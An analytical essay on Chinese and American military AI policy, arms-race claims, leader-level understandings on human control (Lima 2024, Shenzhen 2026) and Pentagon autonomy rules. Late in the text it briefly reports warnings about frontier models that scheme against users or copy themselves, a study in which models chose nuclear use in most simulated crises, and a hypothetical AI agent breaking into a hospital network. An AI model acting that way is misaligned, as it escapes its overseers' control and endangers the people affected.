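Less than three months before the white paper, China put uncrewed systems at the centre of a military parade in Beijing. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they included land, air and underwater drones, as well as autonomous combat aircraft meant to accompany piloted jets. The parade shows that China wanted the world to see these machines, but it provides little evidence of how well the software works, how many machines the PLA has, or whether a person must approve each attack.

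Some equipment has moved past the tender stage. Reuters reported that in February 2025 the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Defense One (2025) describes the TB-001, a large drone similar to the American Reaper, as one of the first complete military systems that a company not owned by the state has supplied to the PLA. Neither is clear evidence of an AI weapon, because Norinco presented the P60 for combat support and a crew on the ground can fly a drone like the TB-001 without AI.

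The Pentagon's account of Chinese doctrine helps explain why the PLA wants these systems. As Probasco and colleagues summarise it, the PLA's main theory of war is probably "system destruction", which means paralysing an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts. AI would help find the weak points and direct strikes against them. In a war over Taiwan, the weak points could be the few satellites and radio links that an American fleet depends on. This is an adversary's description of China's plans, and it cannot show how much of the equipment exists.

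### China's defence

China has a good case that it is not the one driving military AI forward. In the white paper, the government argues that it spends less on its military than the United States and other strong military powers do as a share of GDP, as a share of government spending, per citizen and per soldier. It gives no figures there, but it has reported its military spending to the UN every year since 2007.

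China also started later. The Pentagon had a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, five years before Xi told a Party Congress to speed up intelligentization. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many defence experts thought the PLA was behind the American military in developing and fielding AI. Chai and Hsieh (2024), writing for an institute backed by Taiwan's government, similarly judged in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that China could not reverse its lag in the short term, though it could partly make up for it with new tactics and a focus on particular kinds of combat.

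The United States has run large AI programmes and been open about their aims. The Pentagon spent $927 million on more than 600 AI projects in 2020, according to Zhu Rongsheng. That is over three times the yearly value of the Chinese contracts that McFaul and colleagues could price, although a whole budget is not really comparable to a partial list of contracts. The United States also planned to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, according to Reuters. The White House describes AI as a race for global dominance, and Pascolini says the latest American National Security Strategy gives arms control no role in national security.

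The AI systems the PLA wants to buy are not unusual either. Probasco and colleagues note that the United States, Israel and Ukraine have their own AI systems to support military decisions. A Chinese admiral could argue that finding American submarines near China's coast is defensive by any standard.

Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao made the strongest version of this argument in a Shanghai foreign policy journal in 2025. They argued that the United States was building AI into its conventional forces and letting it spread to nuclear ones, which could tempt a state to strike first in a crisis and could also set off an AI arms race. They concluded that China should greatly improve its ability to fight with AI while promoting global rules and looking for common ground with Washington. Under the payoff table in the first section, a state that expects its rival to race would be foolish to hold back alone.

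Robert Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025) that China's secrecy is part of a defensive nuclear posture. A weaker state that reveals where its weapons are makes it easier for a stronger one to destroy them. Rust thinks a more secure arsenal might make China readier to take voluntary steps to reduce risks. Clarke (2025) is less hopeful and suggests that China may consider arms control with the United States only once it has reached at least parity. Both are writing about nuclear weapons. If Beijing thinks the same way about AI, it may never agree that it has reached parity, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count warheads.

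### Where the defence falls short

Military spending as a share of GDP measures the burden on the economy, but not how fast the military budget is growing. If an economy grows by 5 percent a year and the military's share stays the same, the military budget doubles in about 14 years. Total military spending also doesn't show how much goes to AI.

China's late start explains its hurry, but a country hurrying to catch up is still racing. Some Chinese experts wanted to do more than catch up. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* discusses articles that describe AI as a chance to match or surpass the United States militarily.

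The size of the American effort shows that the United States is racing, or at least that China has reason to think so, but not that China is staying out of the race. Ding and Jiang come close to conceding that China is in it too, since they want China to build more AI weapons because of what the Americans are building. They are scholars and do not speak for the government, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile with a programme that follows only China's own needs.

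### Which meaning of "arms race"?

| An arms race means | Is China in one? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeking absolute superiority over rivals**, the meaning Chinese documents imply | Not as far as anyone can show | China has been behind the United States, and no public document sets absolute superiority as its goal. |
| **Trying to match a rival's spending or numbers**, as in China's nuclear promise | Unknown | China publishes no figures for military AI, and the visible contracts are a small and unrepresentative part of the whole. |
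| **Speeding up military AI because a rival is making progress**, the usual meaning | Yes | The five-year plans order the PLA to speed up, and its requests show an emphasis on American strengths. |

China's claim that it is in no AI arms race is therefore true, on the public evidence, if racing means trying to dominate everyone else, but false if it means rivals speeding up because of each other. American officials also described their side's buildup as a response to China, telling Reuters that their thousands of drones were meant to offset China's larger numbers of uncrewed aircraft.

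In a full arms race, the rivals also spend more or take more risk without becoming safer, which is harder to prove. Each country's new systems have given the other a reason to build more. But nobody outside the two governments knows what either would have spent otherwise, and a drone that replaces a pilot may save money and lives.

Beijing could have said that China is in an AI arms race and blamed Washington for starting it, since a government that builds AI weapons only because its rival does is still in the race. Because Beijing instead denied taking part, it has no reason to say what would let it slow down.

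## What Chinese and American leaders agreed on military AI, 2024 to 2026

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, so, unlike the Foreign Ministry, he can make promises for the PLA. American officials have described two understandings on military AI between Xi and US presidents. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen two years later, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Xi and President Trump agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes.

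The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the Lima one, but the only source for it is one official's account. In the months before Shenzhen, the two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of AI incidents, but did not say whether this includes the armed forces.

### One meeting in Geneva

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although the ministry's arms control department coordinates its work on AI. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while Washington saw them as a way to manage the technology's risks. Neither delegation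 is known to have included a military body.

Both governments called the talks constructive in their readouts, but they had different complaints. The United States raised the misuse of AI, "including by China", and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. China also wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, which the United States did not endorse. The meeting produced no joint statement or project. As of September 2026, it was still the most recent official AI dialogue between the two countries, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

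### What the Lima statement covers

After Biden and Xi's last meeting as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself. The wording is the White House's, but Chinese experts also treat the principle as agreed. Sun Chenghao of CISS, for example, advised both governments in June 2026 to build on it.

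This is the most specific position on military AI that China is known to have taken. It requires human control over one particular decision, whereas in its papers China usually asks all countries to be prudent or to keep weapons in general under human control. A computer that could launch nuclear missiles without a person's order would clearly violate it.

A state might want such a computer to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, and a country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to fear such an attack. The Lima principle rules out a fully automatic version. China says that its nuclear command is highly centralized, so it was probably not building one, but it accepted a limit on what it could build later.

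However, the Lima principle requires human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The REAIM Blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier, also covers the information behind that decision. If Chinese warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and Xi ordered a nuclear strike in response, the Lima principle would still be met because a human made the decision.

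The Lima principle also does not restrict AI used for targeting. AI that finds an opponent's mobile missile launchers could make the opponent fear losing them and fire early, even if people control every launch on both sides. The principle places no limits on AI in conventional war, and the two governments set up no way to check compliance. Neither supported a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command a year later.

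### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The readout of the 14 May talks, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), mentions military-to-military channels but not AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed reporters the next day and listed eight areas in which the leaders wanted more exchanges, including tourism and agriculture, but he did not mention AI either, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

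Bessent, however, told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". Asked about this on 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At that point the White House had not formally announced the agreement.

So a Chinese readout can leave out something the leaders agreed on. Bessent had announced the dialogue first, and he was right.

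Trump was less enthusiastic than Bessent. He told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" on AI, but that it was hard to add them "when we are competing with each other". Chinese scholars have used the same security dilemma reasoning to argue that China should build more military AI.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, prepared for Xi's state visit to Washington. The two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

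At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this with a post in which Trump said he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi was speaking about AI in general and did not mention weapons in that sentence.

Each government then published a text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts are nearly identical, which suggests that negotiators had agreed on the wording. In both, the two countries set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the State Council said "in November". The word "next" suggests that both governments counted the talks before the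 summit as an exchange.

The two governments' accounts also differ on terminology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for all AI, but the State Council still used "AI" in the text it published the next day. Xi may have agreed only that Americans could use the new term.

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

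The channel would be useful in cyberspace. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published a paper warning that a government could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital network by mistake, for instance, Beijing could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

The two governments also agreed in Washington to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a PLA drone boat malfunctioned near an American destroyer, the accident could fall under the memorandum, the AI channel or both, and officers would need to know which beforehand. Qi Haotian designed his standard message for this kind of accident.

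The governments also disagreed about what the talks were for. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September Guo said that China wanted to continue the dialogue but regarded the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

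According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the talks to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Testing before release is a matter for companies and civilian regulators, but the part about human judgement could also apply to armies. EconoTimes reported that the talks were still due to take place as of 17 November. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen two days later does not mention them.

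### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of another Asia-Pacific summit. China's readout is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump's remarks appear in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bessent gave his account on CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne carried the Reuters report on it, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

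| Account | What it contains on AI | Does it mention military use? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese readout, 19 November** | Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". | No |
| **Trump's reported remarks, 19 November** | He and Xi discussed superintelligence, without defining it, and agreed on "minimum guardrails". He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. | No |
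| **Bessent on CNBC, 20 November** | The leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. | Yes |

The Chinese readout attributes the sentence on human control to Xi alone, as something the two countries "should" do. It uses "agreed" for other items, such as an action plan for the relationship, so it distinguishes Xi's statements from agreements. AI that "always" remains under human control could include military AI, but Xi used almost the same words in September about AI development in general.

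Bessent described the agreement in three ways during the interview:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved".

The three versions would have different effects on real forces.

| | Any military decision | Major actions | Launching a major operation |
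|---|---|---|---|
| **A ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile by itself** | Forbidden, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| **A general orders an offensive, and drones then choose their own targets** | Forbidden | Unclear, because the "action" could be each strike or the whole offensive | Allowed |
| **Software proposes 300 targets, and an officer approves each in four seconds** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

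The first version would be far stricter than the ban China has proposed in Geneva. The third would change almost nothing, since no major power is known to let a computer start a war. All three require only that a human be "involved", while the Lima statement requires human control. An officer who watches a screen while software chooses targets may be involved without controlling which targets it chooses.

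Put to the five questions, the Lima statement does better than Bessent's account of Shenzhen, even though it covers much less.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| **Does it name an arms race, and who causes it?** | No | No |
| **Does it include China's own forces?** | Yes, its nuclear forces | Yes, all of them |
| **Does it make a commitment?** | Nearly. The rule is clear, but "affirmed the need" is weaker than a promise. | No. The three versions differ, and China has no published text to answer for. |
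| **Does it define its key terms?** | No, though "the use of nuclear weapons" needs little explanation | No. "Involved" and "major" could mean many things. |
| **Does it provide for checking, transparency or a date?** | No | No |

### What a spoken understanding can do

A spoken promise can bind a state under international law. In 1933 the international court in The Hague held Norway to an oral assurance from its foreign minister about Greenland. In that case the minister had made a note of his words and Norway did not deny them, whereas the public evidence for Shenzhen is one official's interview.

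Countries have also kept spoken agreements without a court to enforce them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and they were gone by the following April. The Soviet Union could find out whether the missiles had left, but China and the United States could not check each other's targeting software in that way.

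An understanding about AI could still be useful inside each government. Xi and Trump both command their armed forces, so a general who wants a person to approve each strike could cite what his own leader had agreed to. But officers work from written orders, and without an agreed text they have little to put in those orders. The understanding may also lapse when either leader leaves office.

Diplomats could also use it. An American negotiator could ask which PLA systems it covers, and either an answer or a refusal would be informative. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials make a similar case for the wider AI dialogue, which they think gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

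### Is Bessent's account reliable?

Bessent was right in May, when the Chinese readout also left the subject out. Inventing an agreement would have been risky, because Beijing could have contradicted him and Trump was due to meet Xi again within a month. The agreement would also have been easy for both leaders to make. China has long called for human control of weapons, so Xi could have agreed without changing Chinese policy, and the Pentagon has had rules on autonomy in weapons since 2012.

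But Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to make a general remark sound firmer. The September dispute over "super intelligence" shows that American officials can report more agreement than Chinese documents reflect. Bessent also runs the Treasury, and a defence official might have been more careful about saying "any" decision or "major" ones. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

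Each country also has reason to be cautious about the other's promises. In 2015 Xi stood beside President Obama and said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China later put missiles there, which it describes as defensive. Chinese officials could point out that in 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, a detailed written agreement that China had helped to negotiate. Written promises can still be broken, although a breach is easier to prove.

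Xi and Trump probably agreed on something close to what Bessent described, since it matches what Xi says in public and neither gives up much by agreeing. The understanding gives either military little reason to hold back, because each would need to know what the other had promised and whether it was keeping the promise. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained how the understanding would work as of 28 November.

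The leaders are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments decided which of Bessent's three versions they meant and both included it in their readouts, China would have a published position on AI in conventional war that other states could quote back to it.

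## What the documents have in common and why they stop where they do

Put to the main Chinese texts and understandings from 2017 to 2026, the five questions give these answers.

| Case | Names an arms race? | Covers the PLA? | Makes a commitment? | Defines its terms? | Checking, transparency or a date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2017 AI plan** | No | Yes, as a user of AI | No | No | For development only |
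| **Institute papers, 2018–2026** | Yes; most stress American conduct | Rarely | Cannot make one | Partly | Yes, as proposals |
| **2021 position paper** | Yes; blames nobody | By implication | No | No | No |
| **2022 working paper** | No | By implication | No; supports one narrow ban | Partly | Voluntary exchanges |
| **2023 Global AI Governance Initiative** | No | By implication | No | No | No |
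| **Lima statement, 2024** | No | Yes, its nuclear forces | Nearly | No, but it needs little explanation | No |
| **2025 action plan** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **2025 white paper** | Yes; blames the United States for arms races in general | Yes | In form only | No | No |
| **REAIM readout, 2026** | Yes; China will stay out | Yes | In form only | No | "Policy transparency", unexplained |
| **15th Five-Year Plan, 2026** | Not in its AI and military chapters | Yes | No | No | For development only |
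| **Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it** | No | Yes | No agreed text | No | No |

Most of the texts written for foreigners ask for some form of human control, and none gives other governments a way to verify it. In 2017 the documents presented AI as a contest for China to win. By 2021 they presented an arms race as a danger for all countries to prevent, and in 2025 Beijing denied taking part in one. The arms control texts began to discuss China's own forces in 2025, but described them as forces to modernize. Human control became a fairly clear rule only for nuclear weapons. The texts differ mostly by intended reader. Orders to Chinese officials contain deadlines and reviews, papers for diplomats contain principles, and nearly all the practical checks come from scholars, whose proposals are not binding.

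Researchers have offered at least five explanations for this pattern. They overlap, but they lead to different expectations about where China should be specific.

### Keeping options open

Elsa Kania, writing in Lawfare in 2018, found "strategic ambiguity and apparent preference for optionality" in China's papers for the Geneva talks. More recent studies reach similar conclusions. Mokry argues that Beijing uses limited transparency to look responsible "without accepting symmetric constraints", meaning limits that would bind China as tightly as its rivals. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* describes a government that wants to shape future rules while avoiding commitments on transparency. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, adds that only outside pressure would make China accept stricter norms, and he sees no realistic prospect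 of such pressure.

China could be keeping its documents vague in good faith, because no army knows yet which uses of AI will matter most in a war. A limit an army accepts today may rule out something it needs in ten years. Vague wording keeps those options open, while the request to give up "absolute military advantage" puts pressure on the leading power.

If this view is right, China will be specific about weapons it doesn't want, vague about what the PLA is buying, and less keen on a treaty as its own technology improves. Kania found some evidence for the last of these. In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, modelled on the one for blinding lasers, "to fill the legal gap". Its April 2018 position paper no longer supported one. A few days later its delegation called for a ban, but only on the use of such weapons. That same day the Chinese air force released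 details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The timing was probably a coincidence, but a ban on use would have left the contest legal.

The army's wish to keep its options open explains the 2022 working paper less well. Under the paper, a weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time. That rule would exclude drones that can act independently after losing contact, which an article on a PLA website had called for. An army determined to keep every option open would have objected to the rule, although the paper isn't binding and so restricts the army little.

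A bigger problem with this explanation is that almost any vague text fits it. A tougher test is whether Beijing has ever given up an AI weapon that the PLA was trying to buy. There is no public case, which is some evidence for the explanation.

### What a weaker power loses by being open

The idea that secrecy protects a weaker nuclear power, which Rust applied to the 2025 white paper, is old in China. In *A Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options*, the nuclear scholar Zhang summarizes the general Chinese position as the view that nuclear transparency "has two sides".

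China's official solution is to be open about its intentions instead of its warhead numbers. In its 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised as much nuclear transparency as possible "without compromising national security". A ministry spokesperson had said in 2022 that China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first was itself "transparency" in the most practical sense, according to Global Times' *Japan hypocritical, contradictory over nuclear disarmament* (2022). The United States has at times disclosed its numbers. In October 2021 it declassified the yearly size of its warhead stockpile, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Transparency in Nuclear Forces, Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons, and Nuclear Strategy/Doctrine*.

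Two chapters in the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection by Chinese experts, suggest that this attitude can change. Guo Xiaobing writes that in the 1960s and 1970s China saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Partial Test Ban Treaty as tools for protecting the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. In the 1990s China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. Jin Liang's complaint in Beijing Daily that the REAIM declaration could lock in Western dominance closely resembles China's older view of the nuclear treaties.

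In the other chapter, Liu Chong argued that as the military gap with the United States narrowed, China could consider codes of conduct for cyberspace, outer space, the sea and the air. He also wanted the two countries to explore limits on the research, development and deployment of their conventional and nuclear forces. He preferred general principles to fixed rules, so that the arrangements could change with the balance of power.

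If Liu was right, China should have become more forthcoming about military AI as it caught up. There are small signs of this. Chinese officials now mention the PLA's use of AI and promise "policy transparency", neither of which they did in 2021. But they have published no new facts about the PLA's use of AI, even as their plans have come to sound more confident. Critics doubt that catching up will ever be enough to make China forthcoming. Arms Control Today treats Beijing's demand that the largest nuclear powers cut their arsenals first as a long-standing way to avoid serious negotiations.

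Weakness can explain why China keeps technical details secret, but it doesn't explain why China has published no approval procedure. If the PLA announced that its drones fly home when they lose contact, an enemy would know that jamming was enough to drive them off, so the PLA would have a good military reason to keep that rule secret. But an enemy would learn nothing useful from an announcement that a named committee must approve every autonomous weapon before troops receive it.

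### Diplomats who cannot commit the army

In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), Gregory Allen revealed that the Pentagon had twice asked to discuss AI risks with the Chinese military while he worked on policy at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Chinese military kept the subject off the agenda both times, even though Chinese diplomats were calling for dialogue on military AI in the same period.

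Since then, Xi's purges of senior officers may have made the PLA more cautious. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* argues that generals who fear appearing disloyal have become less willing to back anything politically risky, including arms control talks. A diplomat who needs the army's consent for a specific promise might then find no general willing to support it, and would have to offer only principles for "all countries".

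We would therefore expect clearer promises from people who can command the army. The Lima statement fits, because Xi made that promise himself. Even so, it took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

Two other pieces of evidence fit less well. If the army vetted the 2025 white paper as it does the defence papers, its review did not make the text more precise. Military spokespeople also use the diplomats' language. In March 2026 Jiang Bin of the Defence Ministry said that all relevant weapons must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He applied the principle to American conduct and announced no rule for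 the PLA.

The division between diplomats and soldiers is probably one reason Chinese promises are general and slow to appear. It can't be the only reason, because Xi could settle the matter with an order.

### Software that nobody can count

A drone's software is harder to check than missile silos, which satellites can count. Geopolitechs reported that Jin also gave the difficulty of checking as one reason both powers declined the REAIM declaration. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who argued in 2025 for stronger Chinese military AI, offers eight proposals on AI and nuclear weapons in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (May 2026), but admits that they "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances". He also notes that scholars still know little about how far each country has put AI to military use.

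Verification is difficult for every country, but the Lima statement shows that governments can make commitments without it. No foreign inspector can look inside Chinese or American nuclear command software, yet both presidents affirmed that humans must decide. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that this was a political declaration, not a binding treaty, so the two governments risked little legally. But there is no such declaration on autonomous drones, even though one would have carried no more legal risk.

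Inspection matters only when a state would gain by cheating. Jiang says the purpose of human control over nuclear weapons is to secure the leadership's "absolute control" of them. A leader has that interest whatever the other side does. Suppose that keeping a human in charge is worth 4 to a state if its rival does the same and 3 if the rival doesn't, while handing the decision to a machine is worth 2 and 1 in the same two cases. As in the first section, *p* is the probability that the rival holds back.

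- Keeping a human in charge is worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*.
- Handing over the decision is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*.

The difference is 2 for every value of *p*. The state keeps a human in charge even if it is certain that its rival won't, so it can make the promise without inspections. With these numbers, which are invented like those in the first section, the promise also doesn't require the state to change its behavior. The numbers would be different for a government that wanted an automatic launcher because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike.

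With this change, the verification argument fits much of the record. China was specific about nuclear launch, where cheating would endanger its own leaders, but vague about swarms and targeting, which could win battles for a side that cheated. But the argument can't explain silences that have nothing to do with inspection, because a government can define "human control" or publish its own army's procedures without anyone checking.

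Some limits on military AI also concern hardware. Jiang proposes that China and the United States explore a ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned craft, beginning with a promise not to deploy such craft in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Inspectors allowed aboard an unmanned submarine could look for a nuclear warhead without reading any software. Getting permission to board would be hard, but arms control negotiators have faced that problem before. None of the official Chinese texts in the table contains such a proposal.

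### Fear of accidents and distrust of Washington

Chinese writers on military AI often combine worry about the technology with suspicion of the United States. Jiang warns of algorithms that nobody can interpret, frontier models that scheme against their users or copy themselves, and AI agents whose behaviour drifts over time. He cites a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. But he also reports that Beijing blames worsening threats on the unilateralism of "specific countries", not on the technologies themselves. An article on China-US Focus similarly describes military AI as both a field of competition and a source of common risks for the two countries.

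One reason for the distrust, according to Jiang, is what American strategists call "left-of-launch", which means disabling an enemy's missiles before they fire, for example by breaking into the command system. A Chinese officer who expected such an attack might refuse to explain how AI supports nuclear command, even to prevent an accident, because the explanation could help the attacker. Many Americans are equally wary. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, since an agreement can weaken whichever side keeps it.

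Leaders with both feelings would favour measures that reduce accidents and require little trust. China's record since 2022 fits this pattern quite well. Two of the five features in its proposed ban, machines that nobody can stop and machines that evolve unexpectedly, are about loss of control. China also accepted the Lima principle, and in September 2026 it agreed to a channel for AI incidents.

The PLA's refusals in Allen's time are harder to explain by a fear of accidents, since the Pentagon was offering to discuss accidents. The PLA may have refused because relations were so bad, or the fear may have grown since. Scholars' writings are also an uncertain guide to what leaders think. Xi repeats that AI must stay under human control, but nobody outside the leadership knows how much the danger worries him.

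Distrust is a reason to avoid promises that depend on the other side, but not to avoid rules at home. Jiang himself recommends that both countries unilaterally strengthen their nuclear safety reviews. If Chinese leaders fear accidents with AI weapons, they have the most power to prevent them in their own army. They may already have issued such rules in secret. Publishing a few would reassure other states at little risk.

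### The same questions for the United States

The Pentagon's public rules, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), apply from design to use. Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

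The directive also says a weapon must stop or get more input from an operator if it can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. China has published no rule of this kind for its own drones. But the American rule is flexible, and a commander who intended a swarm to hunt trucks for 40 minutes without contact might satisfy it.

The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop", although many people believe it did. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision imposed no major new limits on development. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines, and it exempts supervised guns that protect ships and bases from incoming fire.

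The main standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It is about as open to interpretation as China's "human control". The Pentagon is also silent on the results of its reviews. When asked in 2023 which weapons had gone through review, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on any particular system, according to *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023).

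The American rules are changing too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 2023 text is therefore good evidence of what Washington has been willing to publish, but not necessarily of what it will require. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal warned that the executive branch can waive or "quietly" revise a directive without asking Congress.

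Congress has tried to limit that freedom. It has passed a law on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A Senate committee's draft from June 2026 goes further. It would make the reviews a legal requirement, require a way to intervene in or stop an autonomous weapon, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Liang considered its final passage uncertain.

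| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Does it name an arms race, and who causes it?** | Yes, and denies being in one. It blames the United States for arms races in general. | The White House says the country is in a race for global dominance in AI and means to win. |
| **Does it include its own forces?** | Sometimes, mostly as forces to modernize | Yes. The directive is addressed to them. |
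| **Does it make a commitment?** | Human control of nuclear use. The promise not to race has no definition. | Human control of nuclear use, and approval by named offices before most autonomous weapons are developed or fielded. It can waive or change the approvals. |
| **Does it define its key terms?** | It describes an "unacceptable" weapon, but not human control. | It defines an autonomous weapon, but not "appropriate" human judgement. |
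| **Does it provide for checking, transparency or a date?** | Not for restraint | Reviews inside the Pentagon and some notice of waivers. Other countries can check nothing. |

### Which silences are China's own

Neither government has named an autonomous weapon it will give up, said how long an operator needs to judge a target, or offered to let foreigners inspect its software. Both are also building quickly. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), and the PLA has a modernization goal for the same year. In his 2025 security strategy, President Trump promises American dominance in autonomous weapons (CIGI, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

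These shared silences can be explained without reasons specific to China. Both countries want to keep their options open, and both find software hard to inspect. A country doesn't have to be the weaker power to stay silent, since the stronger one won't discuss reviews of particular weapons either.

The United States is less open to international rules than China. China has described a class of weapons it would ban by treaty and says it would support binding rules once states agree on definitions. The United States voted against UN resolutions on military AI in 2025 and opposed negotiations on binding rules in November 2026. China's condition may have the same effect as a refusal, but other governments can at least argue with Beijing over whether states have met it.

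The United States has published a rule on who has to approve an autonomous weapon, but China has published no rule for its own autonomous weapons. China also denies that it is racing, while the United States does not.

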